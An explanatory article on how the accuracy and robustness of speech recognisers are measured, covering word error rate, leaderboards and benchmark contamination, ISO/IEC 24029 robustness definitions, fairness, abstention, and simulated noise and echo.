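# Testing whether AI systems stay accurate in real-world conditions: noise, dialects and devices

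## Why an accuracy figure depends on the conditions of the test

An AI system's accuracy is how often, or how closely, its output matches the correct answers in a stated test set. In automatic speech recognition, the branch of AI that turns speech into text, the test set is a collection of recordings with transcripts that people have checked. People use speech recognition in dictation software, video captions, voice assistants and customer-service phone lines, and their rooms, voices and microphones may be nothing like those in the test recordings. An accuracy figure applies to a kitchen or a call centre only to the extent that conditions there resemble those of the test, and finding out how well it applies takes more testing.

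### From sound to text

A speech recogniser first cuts a recording into short slices and measures the energy at each pitch in each slice. A neural network, the encoder, condenses these measurements into strings of numbers that represent the sounds in their context. A decoder then produces the text piece by piece. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) describes several decoder designs, and in most of them each new piece depends partly on the text so far. The output therefore reflects both the sound and what people usually say.

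Some systems make this explicit by adding a language model, a program that estimates how likely a string of words is. For a recording X, a candidate transcript y then gets the score

log P(y given the sound X) + α × log P(y as a piece of language),

where α sets the weight of the language model. The sound alone cannot separate "two tickets to Leeds" from "two tickets to leads", and the second term settles it. It can also do harm: when the sound is poor, a likely phrase may outscore the one the person actually spoke.

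Both estimates come from training data, the examples developers use to set the network's internal numbers. OpenAI trained Whisper, its widely used recogniser, on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet with transcripts of uneven quality. A test set is a separate and much smaller collection. It has to stay out of the training data, because a good score on recordings used for training says little about accuracy on new ones. A benchmark is a test set that many developers share, along with rules for scoring it.

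LibriSpeech, one of the most common English benchmarks, consists of audiobook recordings. *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* (Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues, 2021) points out that this is an odd choice. Audiobooks are read from existing text, so hardly anyone needs software to transcribe them.

### Counting the errors

The standard measure is the word error rate. A scoring program lines up the recogniser's text with the reference transcript and finds the smallest number of single-word changes that would turn one into the other. With S substituted words, D deleted words, I inserted words and N words actually spoken,

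word error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

Suppose someone says the ten-word sentence "please do not move the ladder until the paint dries" and the recogniser outputs "please do move the letter until the wet paint dries". It has dropped "not", replaced "ladder" with "letter" and added "wet". Three errors in ten words is an error rate of 30%.

People often describe a recogniser with a 5% word error rate as 95% accurate. This is harmless at low error rates, but the two numbers are not really complements. Word error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of words spoken. Inserted words count as errors but not as spoken words, so a recogniser that produces enough text nobody spoke can have an error rate above 100%.

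The rate also gives every word the same weight. If the output above had kept "not" but dropped "the" before "ladder", the score would still be 30%, but the meaning of the warning would be intact. Aksënova and colleagues imagine two systems for transcribing voicemail. One has a word error rate of 3% but gets every phone number wrong; the other has a rate of 3.5% but almost never gets one wrong. Nearly anyone would choose the second system, despite its higher error rate. *Voice Agents* (2026) observes that the problem grows when software acts on the words, because one wrong name or number can change the operation even if the rest of the sentence is correct. Aksënova and colleagues suggest separate error rates for the words that matter in a given use, such as times, phone numbers or medical terms.

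They also recommend reporting how much the error rate varies across recordings. A recogniser can have an average error rate of 5% because it makes a few mistakes in every recording, or because it transcribes most recordings perfectly and makes many mistakes in a few. The 90th or 95th percentile of the error rate across recordings distinguishes these cases.

### Spelling, numbers and "um"

Testers must first decide what counts as the same word. Aksënova and colleagues use the request "set an alarm for seven thirty", which has six words. A recogniser that outputs "Set an alarm for 7:30." has made no mistake that a user would notice. But comparing the raw text gives an error rate of 50%, because the first word is counted as wrong (it has a capital), the fifth is also counted as wrong, and the sixth is missing.

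Scorers deal with this by text normalisation, which means putting both texts into one standard form before comparing them. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules used by the public ranking of speech recognisers of the same name. The rules remove punctuation and capitals, turn number words into digits, standardise spelling and delete fillers such as "um". The standard spelling is American, so British spellings such as "colour" are converted and do not count as errors.

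Some choices about how to write the reference transcript have no neutral answer, such as whether to write "wanna" or "want to". A captioner would leave out the "uh"s, while a developer of a dialogue system might want them, because a hesitation can carry meaning. The rule on hesitations and fillers affects scores most for conversation, where they are common, and hardly at all for audiobooks. On Switchboard, an older benchmark of conversational speech, a considerable share of the errors that remained by 2017 involved fillers, hesitations and short sounds of agreement. Some of the gap between a recogniser's scores on read speech and on conversation can therefore come from the transcription rules rather than from errors that matter to a user.

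The effect can be large. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (Felix Akeret, 2026) reports a word error rate of 25.6% for a baseline Swiss German recogniser, and 13.8% for the same recogniser on a second measure, labelled "cWER". A buyer who saw only one of these figures would form a quite different idea of the product depending on which one it was.

Chinese and Japanese writing puts no spaces between words, so a word count depends on where the scorer divides the text. Researchers count characters instead and use the same formula to calculate a character error rate. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports character error rates for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and word error rates for English. The two rates can't be converted into each other. For example, a system that transcribes "ladder" as "letter" gets one word out of one wrong, but three characters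 out of six.

### Public leaderboards

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, has run the Open ASR Leaderboard since September 2023. By 27 March 2026 it covered 86 systems and 12 test sets, according to Srivastav and colleagues. Its main English ranking averages the word error rate over eight test sets of audiobooks, talks, European Parliament speeches, business calls, meetings and a mixture of podcasts and online video. The recordings are cut into clips of up to about 30 seconds. A speech recogniser from Cohere Labs had the best average at that date, 5.42%.

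In a separate ranking that uses longer English recordings, the same Cohere recogniser averaged 9.73%. NVIDIA's Canary Qwen was slightly ahead of ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 on short clips, with 5.63% against 5.83%, but behind it on long recordings, with 11.2% against 7.32%. Srivastav and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including how a system splits up long audio and how it handles the many fillers in interviews and meetings. Outsiders cannot be sure of the cause because the makers of the commercial systems do not disclose how they trained them.

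Another weakness of public test sets is that developers can fit their systems to them. In the crudest case, the test recordings end up in the training data. Akeret compares the 25.6% for Swiss German with published systems at 12.1% to 17.5%, and notes that the public description of one of these systems lists the "All Swiss German Dialects Test Set" among its training and evaluation data without separating the two.

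Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, studied mistakes in the reference transcripts of VoxPopuli, the benchmark of European Parliament speeches. They flagged a word as doubtful when a panel of recognisers unanimously disagreed with the transcript. This happened for roughly 3% of the words, and human annotations, where they existed, confirmed 93% of the flags. A recogniser that follows the audio should transcribe these words correctly and get a higher error rate as a result. The six recognisers with the lowest error rates on VoxPopuli (5.4% to 5.8%) reproduced 18% to 30% of the mistakes. The other five had error rates of 6.5% or higher, and none of them reproduced more than 10%.

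Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, describe a clip in which the speaker audibly begins with "Thank you, Mr President" but the reference transcript omits the phrase. Six of eleven recognisers omitted it too. All eleven included it when a synthetic voice with no connection to the Parliament read the same sentence, so the six are able to transcribe it. Something in the sound of the benchmark recordings makes them leave it out, which raises their scores without helping users. Most of the researchers work at Hume AI, a voice AI company with its own benchmark to promote, but they have released their scripts so that others can repeat the analysis.

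One remedy is to keep the test recordings secret. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) announced eleven private test sets in May, with about 30 hours of scripted and conversational English in American, British, Australian, Canadian and Indian accents. The company publishes only combined averages for these sets, so developers cannot optimise for a single one, and excludes them from the default ranking. Treble Technologies' *ASR leaderboard*, which ranks recognisers on speech from across a room, also uses a hidden test set.

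Keeping test recordings private has drawbacks. The two firms that supplied Hugging Face's recordings also sell training data to makers of speech recognisers, an objection the researcher Wei Chu raised in a comment on the announcement. Hugging Face has asked the firms not to pass on these recordings, but acknowledges that similar material from the same supplier could still give a system an advantage. Outsiders also cannot check a private set for transcript errors like those found in VoxPopuli.

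### When use differs from the test

Even a secret, carefully transcribed test set covers only some conditions. The surroundings may be a quiet study, a car or a hall with an echo. Speakers differ in accent, age, speed and mood. Equipment also matters, because a cheap microphone or a phone line removes part of the sound before the recogniser receives it. Tay and colleagues count phone lines and overloaded microphones as part of the surroundings. Treating equipment as a separate category is useful because a hospital can buy better microphones but cannot choose its patients' accents.

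Distribution shift is a mismatch between the inputs a system receives in use and those in its training data. For example, developers might train a speech recogniser mostly on adults reading aloud at a desk. A family then uses it in the kitchen, where a six-year-old asks for a story while the extractor fan is running. The software is the same, but the voice, the background noise and the distance to the microphone are all different, and its training did little to prepare it for any of them.

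Tests on children's speech show how much a speech recogniser's accuracy depends on who is speaking. Tay and colleagues tested seven recognisers on English-speaking children, and the best had a word error rate of 18.2%. The worst had a rate of 2.9% on speakers over 50. They also had a speech synthesiser read the transcripts of the children's recordings in a childlike voice. Whisper's error rate was 3.7% on the synthetic speech and 21.7% on the real recordings, apparently because the synthesiser matched the pitch of a child's voice but not the hesitations and unsteady pronunciation. A developer who tested only with synthetic speech would have missed the problem. The researchers acknowledge that their samples of speaker groups are small, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

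The same seven recognisers averaged a word error rate of 4.1% on English sentences that people read aloud and 19.9% on English conversation, before the researchers added any noise or distortion. Bad recordings do not seem to explain the difference, because human listeners who transcribed samples from the whole benchmark, including its harder parts, had an average error rate of 4.7%.

The 19.9% figure is not a general error rate for conversation, because several of the seven systems have since had successors and the rate varies with the conversations used. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) tested about 40 recognisers on private recordings of two-person conversations, using the Open ASR Leaderboard's scoring scripts. The median error rate was 9.64%, and the rates ranged from 6.45% to 31.54%. The lowest rate came from Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, an open recogniser from the Chinese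 company Alibaba, and was only slightly above that system's 5.76% average on the public leaderboard.

For other systems, a change of conditions makes a large difference. CrisperWhisper, a recogniser that the company Nyra Health built on Whisper, averages a 6.67% error rate on the public leaderboard. On Ayllon and colleagues' clips with background noise, such as traffic, crowds and restaurants, its error rate was 57.20%. That was an outlier, since the median system had 20.45%, and the noise test has only 315 clips. Still, CrisperWhisper's public average is within one percentage point of that of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which was among the ten strongest systems in the private test. None of those ten exceeded 19.51% on the noisy clips, so the two systems differed there by more than 37 points. A buyer could not have guessed that gap from the public averages.

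## Robustness, and how it differs from accuracy, generalisation and fairness

Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when conditions change. CrisperWhisper and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B have similar public averages, and the gap between them on noisy clips is largely a difference in robustness. Sellers and researchers also use the word for other things, including plain accuracy and resistance to hackers, so a claim that a product is "robust" means little until one knows which sense the seller means.

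The fullest attempt at a shared definition is ISO/IEC 24029, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, a series from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Part 1 (ISO, 2021) surveys the available methods and sets no requirements. Part 2 (ISO, 2023) covers mathematical proof. Part 3 (ISO, 2025) covers testing on data, which is how nearly everyone tests speech recognition. Part 3 is still a draft, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, dated 8 December 2025. ISO members finished voting on it on 28 April 2026, but ISO's catalogue still lists it as under development, so its wording may change. The series covers only neural networks, although ISO received a proposal in May 2024 for a further part on other kinds of AI.

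### The definition and the domain of use

ISO's draft defines robustness as an AI system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". No system could meet this definition literally. For example, a speech recogniser will make more errors next to a jet engine, because the microphone picks up hardly any speech.

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that the definition becomes usable only when a provider states which aspect of performance must hold up and which changes it must withstand. A video filter for children should keep blocking harmful videos, even if it also blocks some harmless ones. A shop that uses cameras to detect theft may accept false alarms to catch most thieves. For a voicemail system, the requirement might be that phone numbers stay correct on a bad line, even if the rest of the message contains errors. The researchers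 also point out that the standards are not freely available, so many people use their own definitions.

A related standard, ISO/IEC 25059, covers the qualities of an AI system and treats robustness as part of reliability in both its first edition and the draft of its second. The first edition became a European standard without changes in August 2024 (ISO, 2024). Voting on the second, *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN, 2025), closed in March 2026. The new draft defines robustness as maintaining "functional correctness", meaning correct results with the needed precision. An earlier draft (ISO, 2022) listed some of the circumstances covered, including unfamiliar or invalid inputs, outside interference and harsh environments.

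Making robustness part of reliability is slightly awkward. *ISO 25010*, the general software standard that ISO/IEC 25059 extends, defines reliability in terms of specified functions, conditions and time periods, whereas robustness is supposed to hold under any circumstances. In practice, someone has to specify the circumstances for robustness too.

The tool for doing so is the domain of use, the range of inputs, users and settings a system is meant to handle. ISO's example in Part 2 is a face-capture system whose domain includes faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, typically with more than 70% of the face visible. ISO's draft of Part 3 distinguishes unusual conditions inside the domain from conditions outside it.

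The draft's example for speech is a recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Poor microphones, background conversations and damaged audio files can all occur when people speak German in Germany, so handling them is a matter of in-domain robustness. The same applies to English technical terms that have become part of German, because rare words still belong to the language. Austrian German has its own words and pronunciations, so the draft treats it as a matter of out-of-domain robustness (the draft's term is "out-of-distribution"). Testing the recogniser on Austrian speakers helps a customer in Vienna decide whether to use it, but does not imply that it was built for Austria.

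A national border is a convenient place to draw this line, but dialects can cross it. Bavarian dialects are also spoken in Austria, so a farmer near Passau may sound more like an Austrian neighbour than like a newsreader in Hamburg. Under the draft's wording, the farmer is inside the domain unless the provider describes the domain more narrowly.

### Four properties a tester can check

Keeping performance steady can mean different things for the output, and ISO/IEC 24029 distinguishes four properties: stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability.

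Stability means that the output stays the same when the input changes in a specified way. A tester can add noise to a recording step by step and note when the transcript first changes. Stability and robustness often go together, but ISO warns in Part 1 that a system can have either without the other. A voice assistant might misunderstand 10 of 100 commands in a quiet kitchen, then get those 10 right and misunderstand 10 others when the extractor fan is on. Its error rate would be the same, but its response would have changed for 20 commands. An assistant that turned on the lights whatever anyone said would be completely stable. It would score 80% on a test where 80% of the commands were about turning on the lights, but far lower in a household that mostly asks for music.

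Sensitivity is about how far the output moves. It suits systems that produce numbers: if a program estimates a speaker's age, a little background hiss should shift the estimate by a year or two at most. It also applies to a system's confidence. Adding a friendly sentence to a product review, for instance, should not make a program much less confident that the review is positive. (According to a note in Part 2, a more sensitive network is less likely to change its output when a change in the input is informative. This looks like a slip, since one would expect the opposite.)

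Relevance concerns which parts of the input influence the output most. An engineer might check that a network recognises a vehicle by its wheels rather than the road behind it. A similar check would suit the recognisers that omitted "Thank you, Mr President" only from genuine Parliament recordings. Experts can disagree about the results, and ISO suggests agreeing beforehand on a way to settle disputes, such as a vote. Each analysis also covers only one input, so it is hard to draw general conclusions.

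Reachability is whether a system that takes a series of actions, each affecting what comes next, can end up in a particular state, such as a collision between aircraft. It applies to a voice agent that books and cancels flights, but not to plain transcription. Tests can miss a rare sequence of actions that leads to an unwanted state, so ISO's draft recommends testing only where the range of outputs is small enough and testers can try enough sequences.

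### Proof and testing

Part 2 is about proving these properties instead of estimating them from samples. An engineer describes the network as a mathematical function, writes the requirement as a formula and runs a program that returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. The requirement might be that a photo the network correctly labels "car" keeps that label under every rotation of up to 5 degrees. A proof covers every angle in that range, but only for that photo, which is why ISO calls such a property local. A global property holds for all possible inputs. Global properties are easier to state when each input number has a clear meaning, such as the distance between two aircraft, than when the inputs are thousands of pixels.

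It is hard to prove that modern speech recognisers are robust. In 2023 ISO noted that formal methods can have trouble with scale, and that one component of transformers, the type of network behind Whisper and many other recognisers, is especially difficult to verify. A more basic obstacle is that someone has to express the range of changes as a formula, which is easy for a rotation or a limit on added noise but very hard for all the ways people from Graz might say a sentence. A tester can instead record people from Graz, which is the approach in Part 3, but this gives no guarantee about speakers who weren't recorded.

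### Accuracy

Robustness is how well a system maintains its accuracy when conditions change, however high or low that accuracy is. A speech recogniser that gets 40% of the words wrong in both a quiet room and a noisy one is robust to noise, but too inaccurate to be useful in either.

*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) separates three quantities: accuracy on normal inputs, robustness, and accuracy on perturbed inputs. A simple case shows how they can fit together. Suppose a system answers only yes or no and is right with probability A in normal conditions. In noise it keeps its answer with probability R, whether or not that answer was right. It is then right in noise if it started right and kept its answer, or started wrong and switched:

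accuracy in noise = A × R + (1 − A) × (1 − R).

With A = 90% and R = 80%, this comes to 74%. If R is only 40%, a system with A = 90% is right 42% of the time in noise, while one with A = 70% is right 46% of the time. So when R is below one half, improving normal accuracy makes the results in noise worse, as noted in the paper. Speech recognition is unlikely to show this reversal, because a sentence has many possible wrong transcripts and switching from one of them rarely produces the right one. But it still needs both high normal accuracy and a small loss of accuracy in noise to give good results there.

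### Generalisation

Generalisation is how well a system handles examples it did not see in training. Robustness is how well it handles new examples that also come from different conditions. The terms overlap in practice, since many researchers also speak of generalisation to new conditions and measure both with the same accuracy scores. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* criticises this practice for lacking theoretical justification and proposes a separate measure.

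ISO's draft also blurs this distinction. It suggests cross-validation, in which developers split their data into parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat. Consistent scores show that the result does not depend much on which examples were used for training. But all the parts come from the same pool of data, so if the pool includes no Austrians, developers cannot learn from this test how well the system works for Austrians. The draft does describe the method as a rough estimate.

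For safety-critical systems, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) proposes dividing the highest tolerable failure rate between failures of robustness and all other failures on new inputs. If a voice control may fail once in 1,000 commands, engineers could allow 0.4 failures per 1,000 for abnormal conditions and 0.6 for ordinary commands. Both kinds of failure then count towards one limit, so a steady but high error rate would not be acceptable. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) similarly calls a method robust only if its errors are small on both familiar and different data. This conflicts with ISO's definition, which does not require the level of performance to be good.

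### Fairness

Fairness between groups means that a system works about equally well for, say, women and men. It is easy to confuse with robustness because tests of both compare error rates. ISO's draft separates them by purpose. Comparing results with and without some feature to understand a system better is performance analysis, while a robustness test measures how the system responds to an unwanted condition.

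A system can pass a robustness test and still be unfair, as one of the draft's examples illustrates. The system's domain has equal numbers of male and female speakers, but a customer uses it where 80% are men. Suppose the error rate is 4% for men and 8% for women, and everyone speaks equally often. The average is 6% in the test and 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 8% = 4.8% at the customer's site. The draft treats the changed proportions as a robustness concern, and the system passes easily because the average has improved, yet the error rate for women is still twice that for men. At a site where 80% of the speakers are women, the average rises to 7.2%, although no individual gets worse results than before.

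Individual fairness, the idea that similar people should get similar results, is much closer to robustness. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) treats it as a form of robustness because both require that a small difference in the input cause only a small difference in the output. Monitoring individual fairness in a system in use means keeping all past decisions to compare with new ones, while a few running statistics are enough to monitor fairness between groups.

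### Deliberate attack

An attacker looks for the worst case, which ordinary testing may never find. Suppose one noise pattern in a million makes a recogniser output "unlock the door". A tester who plays street noise will almost certainly miss that pattern, and it hardly matters in normal use, but an attacker who finds it can play it every time.

ISO's draft counts resistance to attacks that use doctored inputs as in-domain robustness, presumably because a doctored input differs only slightly from a normal one. To test it, the draft suggests applying known attack methods, limiting how much they change the input, and counting how often the system gets the answer wrong. A good result is evidence of resistance only to the methods tested. CEN's draft also lists resistance as a separate quality under security.

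Keeping attacks separate from natural changes is more useful to a buyer. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of medical image recognition that both measured robustness by the loss of diagnostic performance. One tested a detector of kidney cancer against six kinds of attack. The other trained a detector of tuberculosis on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Only the second kind of test would help a hospital that worries about unfamiliar patients. Developers may also have to choose between accuracy and resistance to attacks, because batch normalisation, a common training technique, can improve accuracy on normal inputs while making some networks easier to attack.

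### How large a drop is acceptable?

In 2021 ISO described a simple test in Part 1, which measures performance on a reference set and again in changed conditions, and calls the system robust if the drop is small enough. The draft of Part 3 requires the provider to choose a threshold before the assessment, and the system counts as robust to the tested conditions if the drop is below it. The draft gives no numbers, because the right threshold depends on the task and the setting. For example, a drop that is trivial when searching podcasts could be dangerous when recognising drug names.

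The rule can produce odd results. Suppose a buyer tests two speech recognisers in a quiet room and in a café, and allows accuracy to fall by at most 3 percentage points.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the quiet room | 5% | 12% |
| Errors in the café | 10% | 14% |
| Absolute drop | 5 points | 2 points |
| Relative rise in errors | 100% | 17% |
| Limit of 3 points on the drop | fails | passes |
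| Ceiling of 12% errors in every condition | passes | fails |

B passes and A fails, although A makes fewer errors in both places. A's developer could make it pass by making it less accurate in the quiet room. If A had 8% errors there and still 10% in the café, its drop would be only 2 points.

Using the relative drop does not help. A's errors double and B's rise by a sixth, so B looks even better. Relative figures also depend on whether one measures accuracy or errors. A's accuracy falls from 95% in the quiet room to 90% in the café, a relative drop of about 5%, and B's falls from 88% to 86%, a relative drop of about 2%. Both systems would therefore pass a 10% limit on relative change if it applied to accuracy, and both would fail if it applied to errors.

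A ceiling on errors in every condition gives the sensible answer here because it limits the errors users experience. But the buyer has to choose the conditions with care, since some noise makes speech unintelligible to people too, and may need different ceilings for different conditions. A ceiling also doesn't measure how sharply errors rise between conditions. A system C with 2% errors in the quiet room and 11% in the café would pass the 12% ceiling and beat B in both places, but its errors would have risen more than fivefold, and a slightly louder café might push it far over the limit. The size of the drop in accuracy is a useful clue about untested conditions, so a buyer would do best to set ceilings as the requirement and ask for the drop as well.

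The rule determines only whether a system is robust. ISO/IEC 25059 lists correctness as a separate quality, and a buyer can require both. But a seller can easily quote the robustness result alone, and B would then have a certificate that A lacks.

The draft also offers a more direct test for changes that a tester can reproduce exactly. The tester applies the change to many inputs and counts how many fail, for example because the output changes. This test would catch the kitchen assistant whose errors moved from 10 commands to 10 others, because its response changed for 20% of the commands even though its performance drop was zero.

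### Who decides what is in the domain

ISO's draft covers a system's whole life. At the outset, the provider has to document its robustness objectives and how it will measure them. Before release, it tests the system against each perturbation separately where possible, then against meaningful combinations, such as a strong accent on a bad phone line. Once the system is in use, the provider must regularly collect data that represent actual use and check them against the same thresholds, more often where the risks are higher. A system that keeps learning needs tests on both old and new kinds of data. Hardware changes also call for tests, and the draft recommends a final assessment at retirement to inform the design of the system's successor.

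Two provisions give the provider considerable freedom during development. A provider that set no threshold at the outset can choose one after seeing baseline results. It can also adjust the definition of the domain.

Suppose a company is developing a telephone system for customers all over Germany. In a trial with 1,000 callers, the error rate is 6% for the 900 who speak something close to standard German and 30% for the 100 who speak a strong dialect. If all callers speak the same amount, the overall rate is 8.4%. If the company then changes the domain from "German as spoken in Germany" to "standard German", the in-domain error rate falls to 6% and the dialect speakers' 30% is counted as out-of-domain, even though the software and the people who will call are the same.

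Narrowing a product's domain is sometimes honest. A company whose product cannot cope with Swiss German should say so, because a stated limit is better than a vague promise. But users also need to be able to stay within that limit. Someone at a face scanner can turn towards the camera, but a caller cannot simply stop speaking in their dialect for a phone call, and may have no other way to reach the company.

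As a safeguard, the draft requires the provider to document the domain and its defining attributes, and the regular checks on data from actual use should reveal that dialect speakers are calling. But those checks come after release, and the draft lets the provider choose whether to assess in-domain or out-of-domain robustness. It does not clearly require a test of the group the provider has excluded. According to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, aviation engineers treat a lack of robustness in conventional software as a defect in the requirements. By that standard, a domain that leaves out a tenth of the expected callers is itself a defect. A buyer can guard against this by defining the domain from its own list of users before seeing any results, and by asking for the error rates of every group the provider has left out.

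### Declining to answer

Some systems refuse to process bad input. A voice assistant may ask the speaker to repeat a command, and a telephone system may pass the caller to a person. Under ISO's draft, this counts as a way to achieve robustness through organisational measures instead of the neural network alone. The assessment can then focus on whether the system detects when it should hand over.

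When a system can abstain from answering, a low error rate can overstate how well it serves users. Suppose a recogniser hears 1,000 commands in a noisy workshop and gets 200 wrong. Its developer adds a feature that declines 300 commands, including 180 of those it would have got wrong. It now answers 700 and gets 20 wrong, so its error rate on answered commands falls from 20% to 2.9%. But the number of commands it carries out correctly also falls, from 800 to 680.

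Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a mistake does and what happens to the 300. If the commands control a crane and an operator can take over at once, it is almost certainly an improvement. For someone who cannot use their hands and relies on the assistant to make a phone call, a refusal may be as bad as an error. CEN's draft treats part of this as a separate quality, "intervenability", which is how well an operator can step in in time to prevent harm.

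Results also depend on how the tester scores recordings that the system declines to transcribe. If a recogniser returns no text for a recording, every spoken word counts as deleted and the word error rate for that recording is 100%. If the tester instead leaves unanswered recordings out of the calculation, a provider can meet almost any error-rate ceiling by having the system decline enough of the difficult ones. A tester should therefore report the share of inputs the system declined next to the error rate on the rest, for each condition and each group of speakers. Otherwise a system could pass a fairness test by refusing 40% of callers with a dialect and only 5% of those with a standard accent.

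Detecting unfamiliar input also differs from detecting likely mistakes. The draft describes out-of-distribution detection as flagging inputs that lie completely outside the system's range. A speaker of standard German on a crackling line is well inside that range, but the recogniser may still get half the words wrong. Conversely, the recogniser may understand many Austrians perfectly well, and a detector that sends all of them to a human operator would slow the service for no benefit.

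## Noise, echo and damaged recordings

Many things, such as a crackling phone line, can change speech before a recogniser receives it. Droppo and Acero, in *Environmental Robustness*, use the term "acoustic environment" for everything that happens to speech between the mouth and the digital recording, including the effects of other sounds, the room, the microphone and the connection. A tester can add such changes to clean speech on a computer, or record people in places where the changes occur. Simulating the changes is far cheaper, but it is still unclear how well the results predict those from recordings made in real conditions.

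### Measuring noise and echo

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of the speech with the power of the unwanted sound. In decibels,

signal-to-noise ratio = 10 × log₁₀(speech power / noise power).

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the speech has 100 times the power of the noise. At 10 dB it has ten times the power, at 0 dB the two are equal, and at −10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the speech. If a woman's voice reaches a kitchen microphone at 60 dB and the noise of the extractor fan reaches it at 50 dB, the ratio is 10 dB. If she then moves twice as far from the microphone, her voice drops by about 6 dB (ignoring echo) while the fan noise stays the same, so the ratio falls to about 4 dB.

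Published signal-to-noise ratios can be hard to compare because testers measure speech power differently. If half of a recording is pauses, the average speech power over the whole file is half the average over the spoken parts, so two testers can label the same file 7 dB and 10 dB. The sign can also be unclear. In *PAREDA*, Jin, Srirag and Joshi (2026) added "-10dB background white noise" to discussions of research papers. Whisper's error rate on the Australian speaker rose only from 18.2% to 22.5%, which suggests that the noise was 10 dB quieter than the speech. At a signal-to-noise ratio of -10 dB, the noise would have had ten times the power of the speech, and the error rate would probably have risen more.

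Echo has two common measures. Reverberation time, or RT60, is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 dB after its source stops. A furnished living room might have an RT60 of about 0.4 seconds and a large hall well over a second. The direct-to-reverberant ratio compares the sound that travels straight to the microphone with the sound that arrives after reflecting off surfaces. This ratio can change while the RT60 stays the same. When a speaker in a large hall moves from 4 to 16 metres from the microphone, the direct sound loses about 12 dB while the reflections stay roughly as loud. The tail of each vowel then covers more of the quiet consonant that follows it.

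### Competing voices, phone lines and clipping

A fan produces a nearly constant mix of pitches, which a speech recogniser can learn to ignore. A second voice is harder to ignore because it covers the same pitches as the first, changes just as fast and also consists of words. Nothing in the sound indicates which speaker to transcribe, and a language model will rate both speakers' sentences as plausible.

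*Improving Speech Recognition Performance in Noisy Environments by Enhancing Lip Reading Accuracy*, a 2023 paper, reports that babble, the sound of many people talking at once, raised a recogniser's word error rate from 2.7% in clean conditions to 32.5% at 0 dB. Adding video of the speaker's lips lowered it to 22.4%, presumably because the lips show whose words to follow.

Noises with the same signal-to-noise ratio can hide different amounts of speech. A competing talker pauses, so some words are audible in the gaps, but a steady hiss at the same average power has no gaps. In *Speech recognition in adverse conditions*, Katkov, Liotta and Vietti (2026) therefore also calculate a "glimpse proportion", the share of the speech that stays audible from moment to moment. This measure helps show whether errors come from a weak recogniser or from a recording with little audible speech.

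Traditional phone lines sample sound 8,000 times a second, so they can only carry frequencies below 4,000 Hz. Much of the hiss that distinguishes "s" from "f" lies above that limit. A codec, a program that compresses sound for transmission, then discards more detail. The landline codec G.711 rounds each sample to one of 256 levels. The original GSM mobile codec instead sends a compact description of the voice, at about a fifth of the data rate. On internet calls, a poor connection can lose or delay pieces of the sound. *Research on the impact of network degradation on automatic speech recognition models* describes a Russian benchmark that simulates this.

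Clipping happens when sound is too loud for the equipment, which cuts off the peaks of the sound wave and leaves them flat. Turning the volume down afterwards does not bring the peaks back, and the flat tops add harsh overtones that were not in the voice.

### Adding damage to clean speech

To build a synthetic test, a tester starts with clean recordings and their transcripts. For noise, the tester picks a recording of, say, a café and multiplies it by a factor g before adding it to the speech:

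g = √(speech power / (noise power × 10^(target ratio / 10))).

If the speech has power 4, the noise has power 1 and the target is 10 dB, g is √0.4, or about 0.63. The scaled noise then has power 0.4, a tenth of the speech's power.

To simulate echo, the tester needs a room impulse response, which is what a microphone in the room picks up after a very short click. A digital recording is a series of numbers, and each can be treated as a tiny click. The tester replaces each number with a copy of the room's response, scaled by that number, and adds up the copies. The result is the speech as it would have sounded in that room. Engineers can measure the response on site or compute it from the room's shape and materials. If the test also includes a phone line, the tester applies the codec last, as in a real call.

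When testers add noise or echo to a clean recording, the voice, words and transcript stay the same, so any extra errors come from the change. Testers can also increase the noise or echo step by step. Comparing each recording with its own damaged copy gives a more precise estimate of the effect than comparing different recordings. In *RIR-Mega-Speech* (2026), Whisper's small version had a word error rate of 5.20% on 1,500 clean recordings and 7.70% on copies with echo, an estimated rise of 2.50 percentage points (uncertainty range 2.06 to 2.98).

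But noise also changes how people speak. In a loud place they raise their voices, speak at a higher pitch and stretch their vowels, which is called the Lombard effect. Hardly any real diners would sound like a calm voice with restaurant noise added. This could bias the test in either direction, because a raised voice improves the signal-to-noise ratio but may also sound less like the recogniser's training data. Most synthetic tests also leave out people turning their heads, and the clean recordings they start from may already contain noise. Katkov and colleagues used recordings from Common Voice, which volunteers make on their own equipment, so some of them probably did.

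### Recording in noisy places

The CHiME challenges, a series of research competitions, pushed the field towards real recordings. For the third, in 2015, people read newspaper sentences to a tablet computer on buses, in cafés, in pedestrian areas and at street junctions, and the organisers also supplied simulated versions. The fifth and sixth used recordings of dinner parties in people's homes, where guests interrupted each other and walked about while cooking. The ninth, which opened in 2025, has one task on simultaneous conversations in one room, with video, and another on making conversation easier to follow for people with hearing loss.

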